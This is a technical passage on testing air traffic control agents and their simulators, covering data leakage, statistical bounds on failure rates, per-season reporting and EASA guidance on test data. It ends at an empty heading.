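The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0.158 means that the shares of generated and real flights that have finished descending differ by 15.8 percentage points at the time when the gap is largest. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the times in one set would have to change to match the other set.

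| Version of the model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance (seconds) | Error in the average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 0.158 | 31.8 | 28.3 |
| Mixture of 16 normal distributions | 0.086 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Normalising flow (a neural network) | 0.077 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| BADA alone | – | – | 168 |

All three learned versions are far better than BADA. However, most of the 31.8 seconds comes from an error in the average rather than a difference in spread. At 2,000 feet a minute, an error of 28.3 seconds is about 940 feet, close to the vertical separation minimum. The error builds up over a descent of more than 20,000 feet, so it should be smaller for the shorter descents that controllers often use.

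A distance of 0.158 would be unlikely to arise by chance with more than about 75 independent test flights, so the distributions almost certainly differ. Keane and colleagues set no threshold for an acceptable difference, partly because BADA makes only a single prediction and so provides no distribution to compare with. They say the twin uses one normal distribution. Pepper and colleagues describe mixtures but report the figures for the single distribution, so the twin may now be more accurate than those figures suggest.

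The test also covers only descents without level, speed or procedural constraints. The researchers removed the constrained descents, so the figures do not measure how accurately the twin simulates them. An agent can impose such constraints itself, for example by telling a pilot to be level by a certain waypoint.

### A test week from the training period

Pepper and colleagues also tested the average prediction on individual flights. They started the twin from recorded positions, gave the aircraft the clearances that controllers had actually issued, and compared the simulated flights with the real ones. These are the mean absolute errors for descending 737-800s, meaning the average size of the error regardless of its direction:

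| Quantity | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.77 | 22.95 |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The twin's errors are 27% and 44% smaller. But the test flights came from the week starting 1 July 2019, which is within the model's training period. Neither Pepper and colleagues nor Keane and colleagues mention excluding that week from training. Hodgkin and colleagues say they split the flights 80:20 but don't describe separating them by day or week. If they split the flights at random, about 80% of the week's usable descents were in the training data.

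Excluding those flights would probably change the errors only slightly, since the model is too simple to memorise them. The greater limitation is that the training and test flights come from the same summer, which gives the model an advantage over BADA, whose developers calibrated it for use worldwide. The comparison therefore shows that local data improve predictions for the period they come from, but not whether the improvement would last into January or into 2026. The test also used winds reconstructed after the flights, so errors on live traffic may be larger.

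A better test would be fairly easy to run because it needs no agent. Developers could repeat the experiment for one week in each month of several years without refitting the model. If the twin's error in the rate of descent rose to 800 feet a minute in January while BADA's stayed at 1,009, the learned corrections would have lost more than half their advantage.

### Other seasons and sectors

For their later work on climbs, Hodgkin and colleagues used data from five days chosen at random from each month between May 2019 and April 2020. They gave the model the month, the forecast wind and the temperature, among other inputs. Averaged over ten aircraft types, its predictions were at least 20% better than those of a model without these inputs. They again used an 80:20 split, so the test shows that the model can use information about seasons it has trained on, but doesn't show whether it can predict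 climbs in a season it has not trained on.

The study also suggests why a simulator might fail in winter even when given accurate weather. For the 737-800, the wind along the route and the airline influenced airspeed most. Thrust depended more on the route and destination than on the weather, probably because the route and destination affect how much fuel the aircraft carries and therefore its weight. If airlines fly different routes in winter, a model fitted to summer flights could predict climbs poorly even on a winter day with ordinary summer temperatures.

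Developers can also check whether the simulator produces enough variation. Pepper and Thomas (*Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data*, 2023) calculated bounds that should contain 95% of climbs. They fitted their model to two-thirds of the flights from July to September 2019, and on average the bounds contained 97.2% of the remaining third. If the same bounds contained only 85% of January's climbs, the model's average or spread would be wrong for January.

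Climbs and descents may carry over fairly well to a new sector, because the model for them pools flights from across London's airspace. Turns depend more on the individual sector. *Context-Aware Generative Models for Prediction of Aircraft Ground Tracks* (2023) describes a model of the paths that aircraft take through one busy British sector. This model implicitly includes local procedures and controllers' instructions, and it was judged by how well it reproduced the overall flow of traffic. Such a model could not be fitted to a sector whose records are all held out. It would also be unsuitable for aircraft under an agent's control, because their turns should follow the agent's clearances.

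### Copying the college simulator

For the training college's exercises, the twin has to match another simulator instead of real aircraft. Pepper and colleagues used logs of trainees controlling traffic in the 31 formative exercises, with 32 runs of each. They replayed every run in the twin by issuing the trainee's clearances at the same simulated times. Every six seconds, they measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the original run.

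The college's instructors suggested that errors below 5 flight levels (500 feet) and 2.5 nautical miles should hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises. The repeated runs make this a stronger test because each trainee issued different clearances, and the twin had to reproduce the effects of all of them.

Averages can still hide large errors. An aircraft that is 10 miles out of place for a tenth of a run and correct for the rest has an average error of 1 mile. The limits are also half the separation minima, so if two aircraft were each wrong by the full 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the distance between them could be wrong by 5 miles. Keane and colleagues propose a stricter check, which is to take the largest error along each flight and look for aircraft that exceed a limit in several runs. If the team tuned the twin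 using the same logs, it could also tune the twin on 25 exercises and check it on the other 6.

### Checking generated traffic

Traffic generated by a language model needs a separate check. Keane and colleagues would first choose prompts that produce realistic scenarios, then compare the generated traffic with traffic from days or sectors not used to choose the prompts. They would compare the coordinations between sectors, the number of routes and the complexity of the traffic, and would also ask air traffic controllers for their opinion.

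Real days differ from one another, so developers need to know how much difference is normal. Suppose the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the complexity distributions of training days and held-out days is 0.06. Generated traffic at a distance of 0.08 from the held-out days would resemble them in complexity almost as closely as the training days do, but traffic at 0.30 would be much less similar.

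*DiTSG*, the diffusion model for air traffic scenes, uses a similar comparison to check for copying. The data were two-minute scenes of arrivals at one runway of Incheon airport in South Korea during 2024, with the last 10% kept for testing. The paper divides the average distance from each generated scene to its nearest training scene by the same average for the real test scenes, which gives 0.953. On average, generated scenes were therefore almost as different from the training data as new real traffic was, although a few could still be copies.

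A scene can be new without being realistic. Another generator, tested for comparison, had a novelty score of 0.947, almost the same as that of *DiTSG*, but 0.250% of its scenes contained aircraft that had lost separation, compared with 0.101% for *DiTSG* and zero for the real test scenes. An agent that starts from such a scene has lost separation before it issues a clearance. Developers should remove these scenes, because they may otherwise outnumber the failures that a good agent causes.

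### Holding the same data out of both simulator and agent

To prevent leakage through the simulator, developers can use a nested design. They first set aside the final test data, then make all other splits within the data that remain. For a test of sector D in winter, the steps are:

1. Set aside all winter records and all records from sector D before fitting anything.
2. Fit the simulator to the remaining records, including its average curves, standard shapes and limits for discarding flights. Choose its settings by splitting these records again into blocks of time.
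3. Train the agent in this simulator, and choose between versions of it on validation weeks from the same records.
4. Replay the recorded clearances from sector D in winter and measure the simulator's errors, without changing the simulator or the agent afterwards.
5. Test the agent on the held-out winter traffic, and report the simulator's errors alongside its score.

Repeating this for four seasons takes four simulators and four agents. A more serious problem is that the simulator is now least accurate where developers test the agent, so a low score may result from errors in the simulator.

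Holding out a season also leaves fewer flights for fitting the simulator, which matters most for rare aircraft. Hodgkin and colleagues had only 205 training descents for the BE20, a small turboprop. The neural network's error in the average descent time was 62.3 seconds, compared with 65.5 for BADA and 17.0 for the single normal distribution. A simpler model may therefore be the better choice when a season is held out.

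Step 4 can show how much the simulator's errors matter. Suppose it reveals that simulated aircraft climb 5% too slowly in winter. Developers can raise the climb rates by 5% and rerun the agent's test. If the score changes from 90 to 89, the error is unimportant. If it changes to 75, the original score is weak evidence of how the agent would perform with real aircraft.

Alternatively, developers can use two simulators:

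| Design | Agent trains in | Agent's test runs in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A simulator fitted to all seasons | The same simulator | The agent has practised with winter aircraft behaviour |
| Nested | A simulator fitted without winter | The same simulator | Aircraft may behave unrealistically in the winter test |
| Two simulators | A simulator fitted without winter | A second one, fitted to winter flights | Needs enough winter records to fit and check the second simulator |

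Developers can fit the second simulator to winter flights without causing leakage, provided nothing from it reaches the agent. They should still fit it to winter days that are not in the test, so they can check its accuracy on flights it was not fitted to.

Using two simulators also removes an advantage that an agent has in a single one. An agent that plans with the twin's average predictions relies on the same average curves that the twin uses to generate the test flights, so its predictions will be more accurate for simulated aircraft than for real ones. In the test of the single normal distribution, the average descent time of real aircraft differed from that of simulated aircraft by 28.3 seconds.

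Even a simulator that passes these checks may be inaccurate for an agent that works differently from people, because the recorded clearances all came from human controllers. Keane and colleagues assume they can assess the twin separately from each agent, but acknowledge that the two might behave unexpectedly together. Developers can compare the agent's clearances with the recorded ones. If the agent often changes aircraft's rates of descent and human controllers rarely did, developers need to test the simulator further on those clearances before they can trust the agent's score.

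## How many held-out scenarios are needed and how to report the results

An agent that gets through 600 test scenarios without losing separation might still lose it in the next one. The strength of a perfect result as evidence often depends much more on how many separate days and sectors the scenarios came from than on how many scenarios there were.

### When the agent never fails

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of all scenarios. The probability that it passes n independent scenarios in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test:

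(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 600 passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, developers should use the exact formula. Project Bluebird's agents Hawk and Falcon did not lose separation in their exams, but each exam had only three runs. With n = 3, the exact bound is 63%, so on that evidence alone either agent could lose separation in more than half of all runs.

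If the agent does fail sometimes, the exact bound (known as Clopper–Pearson) is the failure rate at which so few failures would be unlikely. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated how many independent test runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that an agent fails in no more than 5% of runs:

| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
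| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

Showing that an agent beats the standard takes few runs if it is far better and thousands if it is only slightly better. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while the agent still has a realistic chance of passing. Developers who do this need a bound designed for repeated checks, because an agent that gets several chances to pass will pass too often.

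### Scenarios from the same day

These formulas assume that the scenarios are independent, but half-hours from one day share weather and flights. Suppose the test has n scenarios in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The effective number of scenarios is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 20 scenarios from each of 30 days and a within-day correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 600/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 600/6.7, or about 90. If the agent never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3.3%, rather than the 0.5% it would be if all 600 scenarios were independent.

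Running more scenarios from the same 30 days hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 30/0.3 = 100. Spreading the 600 scenarios over 60 days raises n_eff to 162 and lowers the bound to 1.8%.

The correlation can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, so the test was equivalent to about 130 independent questions, a fortieth of its nominal size. That was too few to separate three leading models, which scored within a point of each other.

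If an agent never fails, developers can't estimate ρ from its failures. They can instead estimate it from a related measure that varies, such as the smallest distance between aircraft in each scenario. Counting days instead of scenarios is more cautious. After 30 days without a failure, the exact bound is 9.5%, so the agent might still fail at least once on nearly one day in ten.

Counting days is also safer if the agent controls a whole day without a reset, because its morning decisions then affect the traffic it faces later. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has a similar dependence between jobs, since each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left. Its analysis has to treat the whole run as one observation or otherwise allow for this dependence.

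### Why five sectors are too few

Suppose an agent scores 94, 91, 88, 85 and 72 in five held-out sectors. The average is 86 and the standard deviation is 8.5, so the standard error is 8.5/√5 = 3.8. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about 75 to 97.

Simulating more hours in the same five sectors barely narrows this interval. If each sector's score has a standard error of 2 points, unlimited simulation would reduce the margin only from 10.6 points to 10.3. The remaining margin comes from real differences between sectors, and developers can reduce it only by testing in more sectors.

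Even if the agent met the standard in all five sectors, it might fall short in up to 45% of similar ones, since 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 sectors, and London has only 32 base sectors. Developers could add generated layouts to reach 59, but the result would then apply to generated layouts and not real airspace. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, applies the same rule to claims about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts.

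### Resampling whole days

The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate an interval without estimating ρ. For a test with 20 scenarios from each of 30 days, it works like this:

1. Draw 30 days at random from the 30 test days, with replacement, so that some days appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 scenarios from each day drawn and calculate the overall score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

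Drawing single scenarios would separate those from the same day and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason. If the test covers several sectors on the same dates, developers should draw each date with all its sectors together, because one storm may affect them all. To support a claim about new sectors, they should also resample the sectors.

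*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that does much the same job. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds

(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different scenarios from the same group,

where sᵢ is the score on scenario i and s̄ is the average. If scenarios from the same day tend to be above or below average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

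Neither method is reliable with few groups. For the five sectors above, a bootstrap interval would be about a third too narrow. If the agent never failed, every resample would contain no failures, and the interval would be 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on small, grouped test sets. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

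### Comparing the agent with human controllers

A target of zero makes sense only for failures that good controllers almost never have. For more common faults, developers need a comparison. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, added comparison groups for this reason. Finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have put the true rate below 2.4 in 1,000, but the researchers expected a few cases even without the drug.

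The agent and the human controllers should handle the same traffic, so that a difficult day affects both. Suppose the share of flights that leave as coordinated has a day-to-day standard deviation of 4 percentage points for both the agent and the controllers, and their daily results have a correlation of 0.9. The daily difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4² × (1 − 0.9)) = 1.8 points. Over 30 days, the standard error of the average difference is 0.33 points. If the agent and the controllers had worked on different days, the standard error would be 1.03 points, and reducing it to 0.33 would take ten times as many days.

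When two controllers are tested on the same scenarios with pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test uses only the scenarios that one passed and the other failed. Without this pairing, reliably telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per controller, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

An ordinary test for a difference is the wrong way to show that an agent is as good as a person, because a small test will rarely find any difference. Developers should instead choose a margin in advance, such as 1 percentage point, and require evidence that the agent is not worse by more than that. This is a non-inferiority test. The agent passes if

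average difference − t × standard error > −margin,

where the difference is the agent's score minus the controllers' and t is about 1.7 for 30 days and 5% significance. Suppose the agent is 0.3 points worse on average. With 30 days the left side is −0.3 − 1.7 × 0.33 = −0.86, so the agent passes. With 10 days the standard error is 0.57 and t is 1.83, which gives −1.34, so the agent doesn't pass. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, and someone might wrongly take the 10-day result as proof of equality.

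The human controllers are also a sample. If the same six people handled all the test traffic, the comparison only measures the agent against those six, no matter how many days it covers.

When experts have to grade each run, their time is likely to limit the number of runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential test for robots that lets researchers stop as soon as they have enough evidence and accepts graded scores as well as passes and failures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one difference took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 with a continuous score. The same approach would suit the instructors' four-level grades.

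### The proposed measures and pass rules

Keane and colleagues list six measures that the digital twin can calculate while an agent is working:

| Measure | What it records | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of separation | Whether two aircraft come closer than the minimum | None at any time |
| Technical safety | Whether separation would hold without further instructions | Parity with experienced controllers |
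| Coordination compliance | Whether flights leave at the agreed level and near the agreed point | Parity |
| Airspace excursions | Total time that aircraft spend outside the sector before they should leave it | Parity |
| Fuel burn | Estimated fuel used in crossing the sector | Parity |
| Traffic complexity | How the sector's traffic load compares with the usual load | Parity |

Pepper and colleagues also count the clearances issued and calculate 3Di, a British score for the inefficiency of flight paths. Keane and colleagues have no records of actual fuel use, so they estimate it with the BADA performance model. They suggest that time in the sector, adjusted for aircraft type, could replace this estimate.

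The parity rule doesn't set a margin, so the developers and air traffic controllers still have to agree on one for each measure. No finite test can prove that an agent will never lose separation, so a report of zero losses of separation should also give the upper bound on the loss rate.

Technical safety is a useful measure partly because controllers fail it more often than they lose separation. Hawk's three exam runs were too few to conclude much about losses of separation, but they were enough to show that Hawk repeatedly failed to ensure separation.

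An agent can pass each measure separately and still have a high overall failure rate. GS and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to reach a goal while keeping safety violations within a limit. One agent missed the goal in 1.6% of runs and exceeded the safety limit in 3.0%. Either figure alone would have met their 5% standard. But the failures mostly occurred in different runs, so 4.6% of runs failed in some way, with an upper bound of 5.1%. An air traffic agent could similarly avoid conflicts by sending aircraft out of the sector, so developers should also report the share of scenarios in which the agent meets every requirement.

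### Reporting by season, pattern and sector

An average can hide a group of scenarios in which an agent is dangerous. On routes that merged and then crossed, Aziz and Wei's three-layer network averaged 0.073 near mid-air collisions per run. It had none with five or fewer aircraft in the sector, but 0.177 per run with eleven or more. A report should therefore show results for each season, traffic pattern and sector, and name the worst group.

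Small groups give imprecise results. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark with ten trials per task, reports a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on a single task when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about individual tasks. Four seasons, five traffic patterns and eight groups of sectors make 160 combinations, most of which would contain very few days. It is more practical to report results for each of these 17 groups separately, along with a few important combinations chosen in advance, such as busy winter traffic.

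With many groups, some will look bad by chance. If an agent is as good as the controllers in 20 groups, and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups. For a test without failures, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of scenarios. Dividing the scenarios into groups raises the bound much more. If 600 independent scenarios fall into 20 groups of 30, the corrected bound for each group is 18%.

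Whether developers need to correct for testing several groups depends on how they decide where to use the agent. If they plan to use it only in the groups where it passes, they need the correction, because each group is another chance to approve it wrongly. If the agent has to pass in every group before anyone uses it anywhere, they don't, because an agent that falls short in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But requiring a pass in every group can reject good agents. An agent with a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent groups would pass them all only 12% of the time.

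Part of the worst group's low score is probably bad luck, so developers should test that group again on new days before they look for a cause. The group may also have unusually difficult traffic, so the report should compare the agent with controllers or a reference agent on the same scenarios.

### Variation between training runs

Two agents trained on the same data by the same method can differ a good deal. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a way to select safe training data and guarantee its quality. On one task, one trained agent had a median safety cost of 54 and another had 14, against a limit of 25. The researchers could not identify the agent that exceeded the limit by checking the data and had to run it.

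If the claim is about one frozen agent, developers need to test only that agent. If they plan to retrain it every month, they should report the scores of several agents from separate training runs and treat each agent as a group when calculating the confidence interval. Five agents give as wide an interval as five sectors do.

### Guarantees for new environments

Recent research combines uncertainty about runs with uncertainty about environments. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for a fixed agent in an environment it has not met, whatever method trained it. In air traffic, each environment could be a half-hour scenario from a different day. Repeated runs of that scenario would differ only in chance events such as climb rates. The method then has four steps:

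1. Set a standard, such as success in 95% of the runs of a scenario.
2. Run each test scenario many times and calculate a lower bound on the agent's success rate in it.
3. Count the scenarios whose lower bound misses the standard.
4. Convert this count into a minimum share of new scenarios in which the agent would meet the standard. The formula allows for the limited number of scenarios and for the chance that some of the lower bounds are wrong.

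Suppose developers run each of 100 scenarios 270 times with no failures. By the formula, they can be 95% confident that the agent would meet the standard in at least 92% of new scenarios. At 50 times real speed, the twin would take 270 hours to complete those 27,000 half-hour runs. With only five scenarios, the guaranteed share of new scenarios would be about 38%, however many runs they added.

Schnitzer and colleagues checked their guarantees on simulated walking robots and navigation tasks, using 10 million runs of each environment to estimate the true values. The guarantees held in every case and were often close to those values.

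The main assumption is that the test environments are independent draws from the same distribution as those the agent will meet in use. Air traffic violates this assumption because neighbouring days are related, future traffic will follow different timetables and routes, and the agent will direct real aircraft instead of simulated ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. Scenarios that developers generated or chose for their difficulty also come from a different distribution, so they need reweighting before use. For this reason, *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) keeps its stress tests separate and bases its estimates of in-service performance on conditions drawn from the intended use.

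*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how a change in the distribution of requests affects models that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests outside one model's scope rose to 30% of the total, the proportion of its answers that were correct fell to 75%. Reweighting the data brought this back to 94%, but the model then answered fewer than half the requests. Reweighting could not help when the requests stayed the same but the correct answers changed. An air traffic agent would face a similar problem if pilots began to respond differently to the same clearances.

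### A sample report

The results below are invented. The developers froze an agent that had trained on one sector's traffic up to June 2025. They tested it once, on 20 half-hour scenarios from each of 120 days between July 2025 and June 2026, 30 in each season. For comparison, they ran the controllers' recorded clearances through the same simulator. They calculated the interval for losses of separation by assuming ρ = 0.3, and based the other intervals on daily differences. They corrected the seasonal figures for four comparisons.

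| Measure | Agent / controllers | Difference (95% interval) | Margin | Worst season | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a loss of separation | 0 / 0 | Agent's upper bound: 0.8% | None allowed | Upper bound in each season: 4.8% | No losses found |
| Scenarios with fail-safe separation throughout (%) | 95.9 / 96.8 | −0.9 (−1.5 to −0.3) | 2 points lower | Winter: −2.7 (−4.3 to −1.1) | Parity overall, not shown in winter |
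| Flights leaving as coordinated (%) | 98.4 / 98.1 | +0.3 (−0.1 to +0.7) | 1 point lower | Autumn: −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.9) | Parity overall, not shown in autumn |
| Minutes outside the sector per 100 flights | 1.1 / 1.3 | −0.2 (−0.5 to +0.1) | 1 minute more | Summer: +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) | Parity |
| Fuel (controllers = 100) | 98.6 / 100 | −1.4 (−1.9 to −0.9) | 1 more | Winter: −0.6 (−1.9 to +0.7) | Parity |

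The developers trained four more agents in the same way with different random seeds, and these kept fail-safe separation in 92.7% to 96.3% of scenarios. The method therefore sometimes produces a clearly worse agent, and the developers would have to test each new one before using it.

Despite the autumn shortfall, the agent may be as good as the controllers in that season, and more test days could settle the question. In winter, where it also fell short, it is almost certainly worse at ensuring separation, so the developers should look for the cause before they test again. They would then need days from another winter, because this one would by then have influenced the agent and may not have been typical.

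## What aviation regulators ask of test data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed guidance on test data in aviation. It asks developers to test a learned system in all the conditions in which they plan to use it, but it doesn't ask them to keep any of those conditions out of training. A random split can therefore largely meet the guidance.

EASA published this guidance in March 2024 as Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. A concept paper is not binding by itself, but EASA can write parts of it into special conditions, which are requirements for a particular certification project. According to its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA was already doing this with earlier versions.

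### The operating domain and its data

Under objective CO-04, developers define an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including geography and weather. The permitted range of one condition may depend on another, so the domain is a set of permitted combinations of conditions, not just a separate range for each. For example, it might allow 18 aircraft in a westbound flow but only 12 in mixed traffic.

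Objective DA-03 adds the operational design domain, a more detailed domain for the learned component that can be narrower than the system's. For example, a system may have to work in any wind, while its agent controls traffic only in winds up to 80 knots and a person takes over above that. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) points out that EASA gives no format or method for defining these domains. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes some and tries them on a collision-avoidance system.

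Developers then collect data to match the domain. Under DA-04, they set requirements for how complete and representative the data must be, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be. They divide the data into those sets (DM-06) and confirm that the test set covers the whole design domain (DM-08). Under LM-16, the performance tests should also cover all pairs of conditions. If the conditions include 32 sectors and four seasons, this most naturally means testing all 128 sector-season combinations.

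Aviation engineers usually follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to a detailed design and back up through tests of each level. EASA's process is W-shaped because it adds steps for learning in the middle. Developers prepare the data, train the model, compare versions on the validation set and measure the final version's performance on the test set. They then convert the model into the software that will run in service and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. If the first test leads them to correct the data or the training, EASA warns that they may need a new test set, a problem Hawk's developers also faced after its first exam.

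### Separate samples or separate conditions

For safety-related systems, EASA explains that an independent test set has "no common data point" with the training and validation sets (DM-07-5). If each half-hour window is a data point, a random 80:20 split of windows complies, even though neighbouring windows share flights. Keane and colleagues present the 80:20 data split for their trajectory model as their way of meeting this objective. EASA may accept some overlap for less critical systems.

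In a stricter passage, EASA states that data should be independently sampled to be representative (DM-07-2). Two consecutive windows from the same afternoon are not independent, so developers who follow this passage would split by day. They still wouldn't hold out all winter data, because EASA wants each of the three sets to be complete and representative. If the domain includes winter, a training set without winter doesn't meet that requirement.

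By this logic, an agent that has not trained on winter traffic should not control traffic in winter. This is sensible for conditions that developers can name and collect data on, but it doesn't help with next year's traffic, which no training set can include, or with a change that nobody thought to list. The closest requirement to a forward split is the one for timeliness under DA-04, which concerns how confident developers are that the data apply to the period of intended use. A test on later traffic would be good evidence that they do.

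EASA treats the use of a model in a new sector as model reuse. A conflict-resolution tool approved for one air traffic control centre may need approval for another, even within the same organisation. The developers can reuse much of their documentation on the model's design, but they have to collect and split data for the new centre and verify the model's performance again. This tests the model in new conditions, but only when someone wants to use it at another centre.

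Developers can set themselves a harder test because they write the independence requirement. Under DA-04, they could require that the sets share no flight, day or sector.

Objective LM-04 asks developers for a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, and LM-14 asks them to check it on the test set. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

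√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. For d = 1,000, 4,000 independent days and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is useless. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3.5 million days. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too wide for neural networks and suggests calculating one from a large test set instead. The margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 independent scenarios, calculated earlier for a test set used once, is a limit of this kind.

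Both methods assume that the data come from the same distribution as the traffic in service, so a narrow limit calculated from July's traffic is not guaranteed to hold in January.

EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year, EU-funded research project to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French laboratory LNE and Numalis carried it out. The concept paper draws on the project's early results and concludes that developers have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and extensive expert judgement. One of MLEAP's methods compares training and test sets sample by sample to check that they have similar characteristics. Developers could also use it to measure how much a held-out season differs from the training data.

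### Later proposals and other regulators

Issue 2 has two gaps that matter for air traffic agents. EASA wrote its three-data-set rule for supervised and unsupervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The guidance also stops at Level 2 on EASA's scale of automation, where a person can intervene in every decision. At Level 3, a person steps in only after an alert, or not at all. Keane and colleagues place their agents between Levels 2 and 3.

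Reinforcement learning also makes "data point" harder to define, because the agent generates its own experience. Repeated runs of the same recorded morning of traffic never produce exactly the same sequence of positions, so the rule is useful only if "data point" means a whole scenario.

EASA has since proposed formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they give the industry technical guidance in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3.

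The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 or ARP6983. They consulted on a draft (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's work list, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, includes a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

| Text | Dates | Status | Reinforcement learning |
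|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance | Not in the rule on data sets |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025, with three months for comments | Proposed specifications | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026, with comments until 12 August | Draft guidance | Included |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in August 2025 | Industry standard in preparation | Separate report planned for June 2027 |

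EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each field of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA's list of affected regulations includes those for air traffic management and its ground equipment. But when EASA (2026) summarised its recent work for a conference in September, it listed neither a second proposal nor any adopted specifications. In the same summary, EASA suggests questions for other regulators to ask developers, such as whether the data are representative and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions. None of the questions is about which conditions the developers kept out of training.

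According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint committee aimed to publish its standard in June 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met that date. Such a standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

EASA's rules do not apply in Britain, where the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates air traffic control. Keane and colleagues cite two CAA documents from 2024, *Building Trust in AI* and *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation*, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the same year. They treat these documents as strategy and early guidance, and rely mainly on EASA's paper for questions about data. They describe that paper as detailed and expect the CAA's developing guidance to align with it.

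### How an assurance case ties a split to a claim

Because the guidance leaves the choice of split to developers, they need to explain why their split supports what they say about the agent. They can do so in an assurance case, which the CAA already recommends for safety requirements. Keane and colleagues build theirs from claims, the context in which each claim applies, evidence, assumptions and justifications. They have not yet published a case for an agent in a held-out sector, but a short one might look like this:

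| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent has never trained on sector D, but it ensures separation there as often as experienced controllers do, to within 2 percentage points |
| Context | Sector D with its 2025 routes, up to 15 aircraft and no storms |
| Evidence | Training logs without traffic from D; results from 120 days after training ended; the simulator's measured errors in D |
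| Assumption | Pilots in D respond to clearances as the simulated pilots do |
| Justification | The test days come after training because many flights in D also cross the training sectors |

Setting out the argument this way makes it easier to notice when the evidence supports a different claim. If the developers had split windows from all sectors at random, the training logs would contain traffic from D and the first half of the claim would be false, though they could still make a claim about sectors seen in training. Results from D alone do not support a claim about sector E. If the routes through D change in 2026, the context no longer applies and the developers need new evidence.

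Each claim also depends on the ones before it. Keane and colleagues argue first that their data are accurate, then that the twin represents the data correctly, then that simulated aircraft fly realistically, and finally that the twin is suitable for assessing agents. An error in the simulator therefore weakens the claim about the agent, even if the developers held sector D out carefully.

### Monitoring in use

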